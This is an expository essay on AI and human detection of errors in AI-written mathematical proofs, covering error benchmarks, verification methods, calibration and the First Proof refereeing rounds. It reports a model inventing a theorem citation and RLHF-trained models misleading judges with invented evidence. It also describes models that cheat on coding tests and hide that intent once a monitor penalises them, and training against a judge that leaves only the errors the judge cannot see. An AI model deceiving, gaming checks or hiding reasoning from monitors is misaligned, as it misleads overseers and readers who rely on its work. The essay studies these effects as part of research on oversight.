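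To measure recall, the team planted 90 errors in copies of five papers its members had co-written. The checker found 60% of them. It did best on mathematical errors (67%) and worst on wrong cross-references (54%).

*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test because its planted errors are meant to undermine a paper's main claims. Two language models inserted the errors by rewriting passages in papers accepted at a 2025 machine learning conference. Filtering out trivial edits left 713 pairs of a paper and an error. Five models then ranked the passages they considered most likely to contain an error.

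The best model, GPT-5, included the planted error among its top three passages for 19.2% of the papers and among its top ten for 39.1%. An editor who read all ten passages for every paper would check about 26 passages for each planted error found. Some of the other passages may contain errors that weren't planted, which the test doesn't count.

Newer models do much better, but the results depend heavily on the model and its instructions. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in copies of 15 astrophysics and 15 machine learning papers. The errors ranged from subtle to blatant and included faulty mathematics, inconsistent numbers and misquoted sources. Some models received one sentence asking for a referee report, while others received 978 lines of instructions on what to check.

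| Reviewer | Instructions | Errors found, astrophysics | Errors found, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | One sentence | 61% | 64% |
| GPT-5.5 | Detailed | 61% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One sentence | 37% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Detailed | 53% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | One sentence | 12% | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Detailed | 37% | 51% |
| Skepthical | Its own | 71% | 77% |

Skepthical is the researchers' own system, which combines several models with computer algebra, test programs and the text of cited papers.

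Zubeldia and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.7 as an agent that could run code and look up papers. Given the one-sentence request, it only read the astrophysics papers before replying, and found 29% of the errors. Given the detailed instructions, it wrote and ran 21 scripts and found 61%. The model and tools were the same, so it was able to find many of the errors it missed on a quick reading.

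Earlier studies also found that models miss errors when they aren't asked to look for them. *The role of large language models in the peer-review process* (Lee, Lee and Yoo, 2025) describes a 2023 test in which GPT-4 found 7 of 13 planted errors but did worse when asked for a general review. *ProReviewer* (2026) gave 115 papers, each with one planted logical error, to systems that write general reviews. The best system mentioned the error in only 27% of its reviews.

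Omissions are harder to find than mistakes in the text. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by deleting important information. The best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 for about 30 cents per paper. Together, the systems found 93, and the seven they missed were all deletions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that the authors reported every measure they took. A careful reviewer might ask about unreported measures, but no sentence in the paper looks wrong.

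### Real errors and false flags

Planted errors may not resemble natural ones, so Google researchers tested their Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) on 29 real errors in proofs or equations from mathematics and computer science papers, all of which had led to corrections or retractions. PAT divides a paper into sections, spends more computation on the difficult ones and merges the reports. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* that PAT found 26 of the errors (90%), while a single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16.

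In one paper, the single call accepted a false claim about certain function spaces, while PAT constructed a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem. The best earlier result on this set was 21%, but part of the improvement comes from matching reports to errors more leniently. The corrections are also public, so a newer model may have seen some of them in training.

The test on 29 errors didn't measure false alarms. Authors at two computer science conferences tried an earlier version of PAT on their own submissions, and over 90% of those who answered a survey found it mostly or very helpful. However, only 56% at one conference and 65% at the other said its feedback was mostly or entirely factual. Authors can cope with false objections because they know the work well, but an editor would find it much harder to tell which ones to ignore.

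Zubeldia and colleagues measured false flags on the unaltered copies of their 30 papers. They report "false-positive rates" below 10% for most systems, but this is the share of flags that are false (100% minus precision), not the false-alarm rate. They counted only clearly false flags and left out ambiguous ones.

Across the main systems, 30% of flags about mathematics were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of flags about general problems. A model can still be good at finding errors when many of its mathematics flags are false. GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions had found 91% of the planted mathematical errors in the machine learning papers. Unaltered papers presumably contain few real mathematical errors, which raises the share of flags that are false.

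Bianchi and colleagues found higher precision on similar papers, even though 54% of the mistakes their checker reported were mathematical. Part of the gap may come from how the flags were checked. People checked the flags in Bianchi's study, while Zubeldia's team relied on Skepthical's own computer algebra module for the mathematical ones, which may also make mistakes.

### Verdicts on proofs

A proof is either valid or not, so an overall verdict on a proof should be more informative than one on a whole paper. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models judge 888 AI-written proofs of university-level problems. Mathematicians had already marked each proof as valid or invalid and noted where the invalid ones failed. The researchers selected proofs on which a model's repeated verdicts disagreed, so these were harder to judge than typical proofs.

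| Model | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for the right reason | Valid proofs rejected | Likelihood ratio of a rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 73% | 55% | 21% | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71% | 56% | 22% | 3.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49% | 39% | 6% | 8.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38% | 35% | 4% | 10.5 |

Kong and colleagues rank DeepSeek first on a measure that balances success on valid and invalid proofs. But an editor who wants to trust a rejection would do better with Claude Opus 4.8, even though it misses most of the invalid proofs.

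GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, and in 94 of those cases it was too strict, for example by treating a conventional omission as a serious gap. Mathematicians also disagree about whether an omission is a serious gap, as they did over the integral of 1/x. Many of the invalid proofs GPT-5.5 accepted were incomplete or contained unjustified leaps.

The closest thing to a gut judgment in these results is when a model rejects an invalid proof without correctly locating the error. GPT-5.5 did this with 18% of the invalid proofs. It also rejected 21% of the valid proofs, necessarily for wrong reasons. So if an editor finds that GPT-5.5's stated reason for rejecting a proof is wrong, the proof is about as likely to be invalid as it was before GPT-5.5 read it.

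The same calculation for the other ten models gives likelihood ratios between 0.4 and 1.7, so a rejection with a bad reason is at best weak evidence of an error. The true figures may be a little lower, because the grading also counted incomplete explanations as wrong, and some of those may have pointed to the real error.

### Splitting a proof into modules

Models can judge proofs better if they check one small part at a time. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, borrow this idea from languages such as Lean, but they keep the proof in ordinary mathematical English. Their method has four steps:

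1. A language model rewrites the proof as a set of modules. Each module states its premises, its conclusion and the argument that leads from one to the other. The model can then compare the new version with the original and correct any differences.
2. The model checks each module separately. It sees the module's premises and the statements of any other modules that the argument uses, and it assumes that those modules are correct.
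3. Another call to the model collects the objections and decides which ones matter, depending on how strict the user wants to be.
4. The process runs several times, and the proof passes only if every run accepts it.

The second step can assume that the other modules are correct because each of them gets its own check. The method doesn't allow modules to depend on one another in a circle. If every module is valid under that assumption, the whole proof is valid, provided that the rewritten version matches the original.

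Language models tend to perform worse on longer texts, and a module stays short however long the proof is. Writing out the premises also exposes any that the author used without proving. In one competition proof, an early result showed that a set S can't contain both a number d and its negative −d. A later lemma treated this as meaning that all nonzero numbers in S have the same sign. That doesn't follow, because {1, −2} has no such pair but has numbers of both signs. A reader can easily confuse the two statements in a long proof, but the model detected the difference when it checked the lemma's module.

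The same approach might help with mistakes like Kempe's. A module for his second colour swap would have to state that the first swap had left the relevant chain of countries unchanged. The method would still miss the mistake if the model left out that premise when it rewrote the proof.

Barkallah and colleagues compared their method with asking the same model to judge the whole proof at once:

- On 200 AI-written proofs of competition problems, both methods found about 90% of the wrong steps after eight runs with a small model, GPT-5.4 mini. Splitting the proofs into modules produced 28% fewer false flags per proof.
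- On 100 arXiv papers with 109 errors that the authors later corrected, both methods still missed roughly 40% of the known errors after eight runs with the same small model. The modular method found more of them and raised fewer objections that didn't match a known error. Some of the unmatched objections may be real errors that the authors never mentioned.
- On 16 AI-written proofs from First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on problems from mathematicians' own research, one run of the modular method with GPT-5.5 found 66% of 24 known errors, compared with 54% for judging the whole proof. Precision was almost the same (77% and 76%).

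The difference on First Proof amounts to only about three errors. The modular method also calls the model once for each module, so some of its advantage could come from using more computation per run. But on the competition proofs, the method still beat the ordinary approach when the researchers rewrote the proof into modules and had the model judge it all at once, so the rewriting seems to help even without the separate checks.

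*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) compared two ways of checking 21 research-level proofs. Judging each proof as a whole caught 8 of the 10 invalid ones. Checking every step caught all 10 but failed to verify 3 of the 11 valid ones.

### Why one objection in eight runs is weak evidence

The last step of Pseudo-Formalization rejects a proof if any run finds a problem. Because extra runs can add objections but not remove them, recall and the false-alarm rate can only rise. Precision usually falls, because the first few runs catch the errors that are easy to find, while later runs keep adding false objections.

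Suppose a single run flags 40% of wrong proofs and 5% of correct ones, the runs make independent mistakes, and 10% of the proofs are wrong.

| Runs | Recall | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio of a flag | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 5% | 8.0 | 47% |
| 4 | 87% | 19% | 4.7 | 34% |
| 8 | 98% | 34% | 2.9 | 25% |

A proof that passes all eight runs is very likely to be correct, but a flag from any of the eight is much weaker evidence of an error than a flag when the model is run only once.

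Real runs of the same model share many mistakes, so the effect is usually smaller. When Kong and colleagues applied the any-objection rule to eight runs of a model they had trained, recall rose from 77% to 85% and the false-alarm rate from 19% to 21%, so the likelihood ratio stayed at about 4.1. Litvak found no additional errors by running the same models three times, so the gain from 71 to 93 errors came from combining different systems. The eleven configurations Litvak lists made 3,641 comments on the ten papers, and a person would have to read them all to benefit from the additional errors found.

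Jayaram and colleagues give a similar example of how repeated runs can create a lot of reading. If each run raises ten issues and has a 10% chance of finding a critical error, ten runs leave the reader with about 100 issues. If the runs are independent, there is still a 35% chance that none of those issues is the critical error.

Checking each objection a second time can reduce the number of false ones. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes OSVerify, in which one process proposes possible errors and another judges each of them 16 times. The system rejects a proof only if the second process judges a particular error to be real and serious in a large enough share of those 16 attempts. The threshold depends on how many valid proofs the user is willing to reject by mistake.

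Judging a specific objection was much easier than judging a whole proof. On First Proof solutions, GPT-OSS 120B had an AUC (0.50 is guessing and 1 is perfect) of 0.68 when it judged whole solutions and 0.90 when it judged proposed errors. OSVerify rejected 58% of invalid solutions while rejecting at most 5% of valid ones, and repeated votes on the whole solution rejected 36% under the same limit. Nie and colleagues chose the thresholds using the same solutions, so the 58% and 36% are probably a little too high.

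They also used OSVerify to review 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI. It found mistakes in all 11, and human experts confirmed the mistakes. The main conclusions still held after revisions, so an editor who rejected every paper with a confirmed mistake would have rejected 11 correct results. In another paper, OSVerify found a mistake that human readers and 12 rounds of review by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro had missed.

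### The FrontierMath review

Models have also found many errors in problems that experts had already checked. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI maintains to test AI systems. Mathematicians wrote the problems and other mathematicians reviewed them. When Epoch AI had people review a random sample again, they found errors in about 1 in 20 problems.

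On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the FrontierMath problems, as Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues (2026) report in *Benchmarks in Leipzig*. A month later, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reported errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI had corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12.

The human reviewers had therefore missed most of the errors. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, and the hardest take days. A reviewer who only reads a problem and its solution can easily miss a wrong answer.

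These figures don't give the AI review's precision or recall, because they don't show how many flagged problems were among the 147 Epoch AI changed. A third of 350 is about 117, so the first announcement's count must have left out at least 30 of the problems Epoch AI later corrected or removed. Some of those may have had only minor errors, which a count of fatal errors would not include.

Stump and colleagues had a similar experience with a set of research-level questions that 49 mathematicians compiled in 2026. Language models reviewed the questions and raised 16 possible problems, which led to 12 mostly minor revisions and the removal of three questions. Stump and colleagues later corrected four more answers while testing AI systems on the questions. Three of the corrected answers matched those OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had given. A strong solver's disagreement with the official answer can therefore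 be a useful cue that the answer is wrong, even if the solver wasn't asked to look for errors.

Models are less precise when they check whether a Lean statement means the same as the original English. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) reports high recall but low precision on this task, so a person still has to review the flags. The check is needed even when Lean has accepted a proof, because the proved statement may not be the one the author intended.

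### How well models know when they are wrong

Researchers can measure a model's confidence by asking it for a percentage, looking at the probability it assigned to the words of its answer, or checking how often it gives the same answer when they repeat the question. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that these measures aren't interchangeable. A model can have well-calibrated word probabilities and still state badly calibrated percentages.

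Stated percentages tend to be least reliable on difficult questions, where an editor would need them most. Michael, BenShushan and Bien (2026) found in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that models are most overconfident on hard tests and often underconfident on easy ones. People show the same pattern in many experiments. The most accurate of the 15 models that answered 200 questions for *ConfidenceBench* (2026) was not the best calibrated.

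*TCSAlgBench* (2026) tests something closer to judging proofs. Models wrote proofs for 398 problems in theoretical computer science and stated their confidence in each proof before a separate verifier judged it. The verifier accepted 11% of the proofs by GPT-5.5 at its highest setting, and the typical gap between confidence and acceptance was 19 percentage points. A newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a gap of 4 points at one setting. At a higher setting, the verifier accepted more of its proofs, but the gap grew to 11 points.

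Claude Opus 4.8 had a calibration gap of about 2 points, but the verifier accepted only about 2% of its proofs. It could have achieved a gap that small by giving every proof a 2% chance, which wouldn't help anyone find the eight or so good ones. For this reason, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) measures both calibration and how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones.

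A model's confidence estimates can be useful for ranking problems even when the numbers are wrong. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least an even chance of settling, and to estimate its chance for each. They excluded 13 after an audit, and the model attempted the other 87. The researchers describe its estimates as "numerically miscalibrated but directionally correct". The model was predicting its own success before it had written a proof, so the estimates don't show whether it could recognise a flawed one.

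### Signals inside the model

A language model's internal calculations can predict its mistakes better than its stated confidence does. At each stage of its work, the model produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Researchers can use examples of correct and incorrect reasoning to train a probe, a simple formula that combines those numbers into a score.

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a probe separated correct from incorrect reasoning with an AUC of 0.95. The AUC was 0.82 for agreement between repeated answers and 0.67 for the model's stated confidence. In 65% of the incorrect cases, the model stated high confidence while the probe's score indicated an error. The probe already had an AUC of 0.79 after the first step, before any mistake had appeared in the text.

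This looks like a tacit gut judgment, since the model has information that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. But a signal that appears before the first mistake may only reflect how difficult the problem is. It would then resemble the verdict of Fukui's reviewer, who doubted the proof because of the problem's history. Comparing correct and incorrect attempts at the same problem would help separate the two explanations.

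Difficulty is a less likely explanation for simple arithmetic. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) found that probes on a model's last layers could predict with 80% to 90% accuracy whether its intermediate results were right. Probes trained on bare calculations also generalized to word problems, with up to 85% accuracy.

So far, probes are better at warning of mistakes than at preventing them. When researchers replaced hidden states from incorrect reasoning with ones from correct reasoning, the model's output became incoherent. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports that a gentler method, pushing two models' hidden states in the direction a probe associated with correct answers, didn't consistently make the models more accurate.

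These experiments all examined models doing their own reasoning. A probe that predicts a model's own arithmetic mistakes may not work when the model reads someone else's proof. To train one that does, researchers would need many proofs with known verdicts and access to the model's hidden states, which companies generally don't provide for their strongest models.

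## Judging work written by AI

Many of the surface cues experts learned from human work were useful because weak mathematicians also tended to write badly. In Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, the mathematician Terence Tao says that a terrible mathematician would also be a terrible writer and would emphasise the wrong things. "But AI has broken that signal," he says. A language model picks up the style of the mathematical literature as a whole and writes that way whether or not the argument is sound.

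Suppose half of all papers are wrong, and that 50% of the wrong papers and 5% of the correct ones are badly written. A well-written paper then has a 34% chance of being wrong. Now suppose AI tools polish nine in ten of the badly written papers in each group. A badly written paper is still as likely to be wrong as before, because the tools removed the same share from both groups. But only 5% of the wrong papers are now badly written, so a well-written paper has a 49% chance of being wrong, almost the same as the 50% chance for any paper.

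### Mistakes that no human would make

AI systems also make different mistakes from humans. In 2025 Tao said that the errors in AI proofs are often subtle, but look "really stupid" once a reader spots them. "No human would have actually made that mistake," he said, as quoted in The Decoder's *Math genius Terence Tao says that AI still can't "smell" bad math*. Mohammed Abouzaid, a Stanford mathematician who helps run the tests described below, makes almost the same remark in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*.

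Referees such as those Greiffenhagen interviewed concentrate on the parts of a paper they expect to be difficult. That works if an author who can handle the difficult parts can also be trusted with the routine steps, but this assumption is much less safe when the author is a language model.

AI in 2025 lacked what Tao called a mathematical sense of smell, the intuition that warns a mathematician when something doesn't add up. He said that AI struggled most with knowing when it had made a wrong turn. He contrasted language models with AlphaZero, a program that learned go and chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero can recognize that a position favors one side but can't explain why.

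AlphaZero learned from the result of every game it played, but mathematics offers no such record, as Tao points out in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Terence Tao*. Mathematicians publish the arguments that worked but not the plausible ideas they had to abandon, so a model has few examples of failed ideas to learn from. In an example from Tao's own work, he and four colleagues thought they had solved a problem and were planning a celebration when one of them noticed that their notes dealt with only 12 of the 13 terms in a formula. The missing term turned out to be worse than the other 12 together, and they needed two years to find a different approach.

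Models have become much better at research mathematics since Tao made these remarks, which presumably requires some sense of which approaches are promising. His later statements focus less on what AI can't do than on what its writing hides. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) argues that a proof can be too slickly written. Human authors leave traces of difficulty, such as an apologetic remark, an unusually careful lemma or a paragraph they have clearly rewritten several times. Tao calls this "natural friction" and says it shows readers where to slow down. If AI removes it, the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones.

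Tao suggests publishing a result only if its authors can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. This would replace some of the lost information for a reader who suspects an error, because people can polish a manuscript without being able to answer questions about its hardest step. The rule would also delay publication of correct proofs that no human understands yet. Tao accepts this and considers such proofs incomplete even when a computer has verified them.

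### Which cues should survive

Cues in the mathematics should stay reliable for longer than cues in the presentation, because an argument that would also prove something false, or that conflicts with a known theorem, is wrong no matter who or what wrote it.

The cue that Aaronson finds most decisive, techniques that seem too weak for the problem, is less reliable. Abouzaid says that the correct AI solutions he has seen "have the flavor of 19th-century mathematics", according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. An expert who distrusts old-fashioned methods would have doubted those solutions. The cue is also weaker for problems that few people have attempted, and researchers now give AI systems thousands of problems, most of which are probably of this kind.

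An author's record is also a weaker guide when the author is an AI. In a June 2026 test, OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro wrote an essentially flawless proof for one research problem and made up a theorem to solve another. That test is the best available evidence on how experts judge AI proofs.

### Ten problems in February

The First Proof project takes its problems from research mathematicians who have solved them but not yet published the solutions. In *First Proof* (2026), Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues released the first ten problems that February and invited anyone to try them, without setting up a formal grading scheme.

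In the organisers' own tests, language models produced confident proofs for all ten problems, but only two were correct, so readers could not use confidence to tell which proofs were right. Scientific American describes most of the outside submissions as "very convincing nonsense", and experts began to question several credible-looking ones almost as soon as the organisers released the answers.

OpenAI attempted all ten problems with an internal model and had feedback from experts. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said six of the solutions had a high chance of being correct. Six days after posting the solutions, OpenAI withdrew that assessment for the second problem, citing the organisers' commentary and analysis by other mathematicians (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026). It still thought the other five were probably correct.

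If those five proofs are correct, OpenAI was right about five of the six, which is about what "a high chance" should mean. But six proofs are too few to measure calibration, and these weren't gut judgments, since experts had given feedback on the proofs. People who had a week to examine the wrong proof and could ask specialists for help had found it convincing.

### Thirty referees in June

The second batch was much more formal. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four AI systems on ten new problems and collected 39 solutions, because one system failed to return an answer to one problem. Thirty experts met at Harvard for two days to referee the solutions. Two or three experts read each one without knowing which system had written it.

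The referees could call a solution essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. The editors then gave each of the 39 solutions a single verdict. Five were essentially flawless and 12 needed minor revisions, so 17 passed. Three needed major revisions, and the editors rejected 19.

The referees seem to have disagreed very little. The editors' summaries mention split ratings for only two solutions. One was split between "essentially flawless" and "minor revisions", which are both passes, and the other between "major revisions" and "reject", which are both failures. For another 21 solutions, according to the summaries, every referee who gave a rating chose the same one. The summaries don't give each referee's rating for the remaining 16, so there may have been more splits.

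This is far more agreement than journal reviewers usually reach. The organisers had told referees to give the most weight to correctness and, in borderline cases, to treat a mistake as minor if they would trust a competent mathematician to fix it without checking the correction themselves. The mathematicians who argued about the integral of 1/x had no such rule. The referees could also ask each other questions about the mathematics, so their verdicts were not completely independent.

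These were careful reports, and most of the rejections cited a specific error or gap. The results therefore don't show how accurate a first impression would have been, but they do show which impressions would have misled a reader.

### Where the proofs were thin

According to Abouzaid and colleagues, referees repeatedly noticed that AI solutions covered routine steps in meticulous detail but glossed over the hardest ones. In some solutions, the support given for a crucial step was an appeal to "standard arguments" or a citation of papers that didn't contain the result.

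One solution to a problem about matroids, which are abstract models of independence, was mostly clear. It covered easy material at length, then covered the crucial step in one vague paragraph that cited important but irrelevant works. All the referees rejected it.

Given a geometry problem by the MIT mathematician Larry Guth, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, attributed it to Proposition 9.1 of one of Guth's papers, and deduced the answer in a few lines. The paper contains no such theorem, but a reader who trusted the citation instead of looking it up would have found nothing wrong with the deduction.

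The error in the same system's proof about random processes would have been harder to catch. The proof cited a result as if it held everywhere, but the result holds only almost everywhere, meaning there can be exceptions as long as they have probability zero. The whole difficulty of the problem was ruling out those exceptions. The referees thought a non-expert would have trouble isolating the mistake.

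Earlier referees had learned to distrust a sudden loss of detail, so this pattern could serve as a cue for AI work too. But a reader must know which step is hard, and the missing friction Tao describes makes that more difficult. The pattern also appears in correct proofs. All four systems solved a problem in topology, and all four explained standard facts at length while leaving out some of the less standard arguments. A reader who rejected proofs for this reason would have wrongly rejected all four.

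Bad writing would have caused false alarms as well. One referee called a correct solution to the topology problem the most poorly written and "least like a mathematician". Another proof was correct in its technical details, but the overview in the middle was at best misleading and at worst a false description of what followed. Three solutions to a problem about paper Möbius bands were correct but closely followed a published proof by Richard Schwartz without giving proper credit. The organisers say they would have flagged such a solution for plagiarism if a human had submitted it.

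A quick reader could safely have rejected some of the wrong solutions, but not the most convincing ones. One attempt at Guth's problem stated two false inequalities on its first page. Doubling every length multiplies the left side of each by 16 and the right side by 32, so neither inequality can hold at every size. A mathematician could notice this mismatch in seconds. At least five of the 22 failed solutions included a statement that the proof was incomplete.

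### A penalty for wrong proofs

In October 2026 the organisers tested five systems on a third set of ten problems. They introduced negative scores in this round to encourage systems to give no answer rather than a wrong one (First Proof, 2026). About thirty experts again refereed the solutions without knowing who had produced them. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) reports their scores for correctness, exposition and attribution separately.

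Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, and declining a problem scored 0. If a solution has probability p of earning 1 and otherwise earns −1, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

which is positive only when p is above one half. A system that knew its own chances would therefore submit only the proofs that it considered more likely right than wrong.

Only Siege, Anthropic's entry, declined any problems. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Siege submitted five solutions, of which three were correct. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra submitted all ten and got seven right. So the solutions Siege chose to submit were no more reliable than Astra's full set, although the systems use different models. Humanize, built on a model that anyone can download, submitted ten solutions and all were wrong, so the penalty evidently didn't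 lead it to detect its errors.

The differences between AI systems matter a great deal to anyone judging their work, because each system has its own base rate of errors. If a judge's flag multiplies the odds of error by five, as in the first section's example, the odds that a flagged result is wrong still depend on which system produced it.

| System | Solutions that were not correct | Chance that a flagged solution is wrong |
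|---|---|---|
| Humanize | 10 of 10 | 100% |
| MerLean | 6 of 10 | 88% |
| Siege | 2 of 5 submitted | 77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 of 10 | 68% |
| ProofCouncil | 1 of 10 | 36% |

A hunch that a proof is wrong is almost certainly right if the proof came from MerLean, but probably mistaken if it came from ProofCouncil, a system that combines several leading models. These rates are rough because they come from only ten problems. Readers often don't know which system wrote a proof, and someone who learned to distrust AI mathematics by reading weak systems' proofs will raise too many false alarms about strong systems' proofs.

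Exposition and citations were poor guides to correctness in this round too. The referees found the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions, so at least three of its seven correct solutions had inadequate ones. About a third of ProofCouncil's solutions received negative scores for exposition, although nine of the ten were correct.

First Proof also reports that the leading models cited the literature substantially better in October than in June. Bad citations had therefore become a less useful cue for readers who had learned in June to look for them.

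### The three withdrawn manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, reporting progress on 372 mathematical problems. The next day it withdrew three of them because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*.

A plus in place of a minus is very hard to notice because it doesn't change the style, the structure or the choice of method. A reader who judges by overall impression has no sign of the error unless it leads to an implausible result.

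Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that by 10 October another 14 proofs had needed repairs, which they consider normal for research mathematics. Together with the three withdrawals, that is about 2% of the manuscripts. This counts only the errors people found in four days, so the true rate could be considerably higher.

Even if the true rate were 5%, about four in five flags from the judge in the table would fall on correct manuscripts.

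Careful reading on this scale is hardly possible. Greiffenhagen's mathematicians estimated that refereeing a paper takes eight to ten hours, so refereeing all 722 manuscripts would take one person three or four years of full-time work. Lean certificates reduce the burden. Leech and colleagues say that 42% of the results came with a complete certificate, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

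Producing proofs costs much less than refereeing them. GPT-6 Astra attempted all ten problems in First Proof's third batch for $36, while about thirty experts spent two days on the refereeing.

### Selection against the judge

One difficulty is that AI work differs from the work on which experts learned their cues. A more serious one arises when developers train the AI on a judge's verdicts, because this removes the errors the judge can see and leaves the others.

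Suppose a system makes 100 errors. Fifty are obvious, and the judge flags 80% of them. The other 50 are subtle, and the judge flags 10%. The judge flags 40 + 5 = 45 errors in total, a recall of 45%. Now suppose that training against the judge's verdicts removes 90% of the obvious errors, leaving 5 obvious and 50 subtle ones. The judge now flags 4 + 5 = 9 of the 55, and recall falls to 16%.

The system now makes 45% fewer errors, but the number of flagged errors has fallen by 80%, so anyone who measures progress by counting flagged errors will greatly overestimate the improvement.

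Training could also disguise the obvious errors instead of removing them. For example, a model might learn to put a confident citation where it used to leave a noticeable gap.

| | Before training | Conspicuous errors removed | Conspicuous errors disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous errors | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| Inconspicuous errors | 50 | 50 | 95 |
| Errors flagged | 45 | 9 | 13.5 |
| Errors missed | 55 | 46 | 86.5 |
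| Recall | 45% | 16% | 14% |

In the last column, the system is no better than before, but the number of flagged errors has still fallen by 70%. It would be very hard to tell from the flags alone whether the system was making fewer errors or errors that were harder to notice. Telling the difference requires counting all the errors with a method that doesn't depend on the judge's impression.

Flags also become less trustworthy. Suppose the 100 errors are in 100 of 1,000 results, and the judge flags 5% of the correct ones. Before training, half of the flagged results are wrong. After training has removed the conspicuous errors, only about one flagged result in six is wrong. The judge has the same skill as before and raises nearly all the same false alarms, but far fewer errors that the judge can detect remain.

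None of this requires a model that intends to deceive, or even training. Choosing the most convincing of several attempts has a similar effect. If each failed attempt has an even chance of containing only inconspicuous errors, then among five independent failed attempts there is a 97% chance that at least one does. A person who picks the attempt that looks best will probably pick that one. OpenAI says that for some of the February problems it presented the best of a few attempts, selected by human judgment. This is a sensible way to find a correct proof if there is one, but if all the attempts are wrong, it tends to select the one whose mistake is hardest to see.

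### Evidence from training experiments

Wen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people are likely to approve of. The researchers gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether answers the model gave before and after this training were correct. Some answers were about long reading passages, and others were computer programs.

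After training, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs, so the judges' recall fell by the same amounts.

This resembles the last column of the table more than the middle one, because the models' accuracy did not improve. The changes in their answers also fit the last column. Their programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the common mistakes that people usually check for. On the reading questions, the models learned to support wrong answers with selected or invented evidence. The models were small even for 2024 and the judges had little time, so the size of the effect may be very different for current systems and careful experts. But the time limit makes these judgments closer to gut judgments than a referee's report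 is.

Training a model against a judge can also make its work easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to solve school mathematics problems in two roles. They rewarded it in the helpful role for correct solutions that a smaller model rated as likely to be correct, and in the sneaky role for incorrect solutions that got the same rating. They repeatedly retrained the smaller model to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones. As training went on, people with limited time became more accurate at judging the helpful solutions and less accurate at judging the sneaky ones.

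The difference is what developers reward during training. Kirchner's team knew the right answers, so they could reward the helpful role only when its solution was both correct and convincing. In research mathematics, developers often have no answer key. If they rely on an expert's impression instead, they reward a convincing mistake as much as a convincing proof.

The same thing can happen when the judge is another AI model. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker et al., 2025) studied a model that sometimes cheated on programming tasks, for example by passing the tests without solving the problem. A second model could often detect the cheating by reading the first model's written reasoning. When the researchers penalised the first model for reasoning that the second one flagged, a small amount of training reduced the cheating. With too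 much training, the first model still cheated at a significant rate but no longer revealed its intention to cheat in its reasoning.

Baker's experiment concerns deliberate shortcuts rather than honest mistakes, but it shows that a signal can work well while people only observe it and then stop working once they train a model against it. Early results of that training can look encouraging.

### More research, more confidence in wrong answers

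Looking for more evidence doesn't always help someone who doubts an AI system's answer. Recchia and colleagues report two experiments in *Confirmation Bias*, a paper for the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). They told participants that an AI system was usually but not always correct, and asked them to judge its answers.

In one experiment, participants became more confident in the system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. Greater confidence is reasonable when an answer is correct, but if research raises confidence in wrong answers just as much, it has a likelihood ratio of 1 and only makes people surer of what they already believed.

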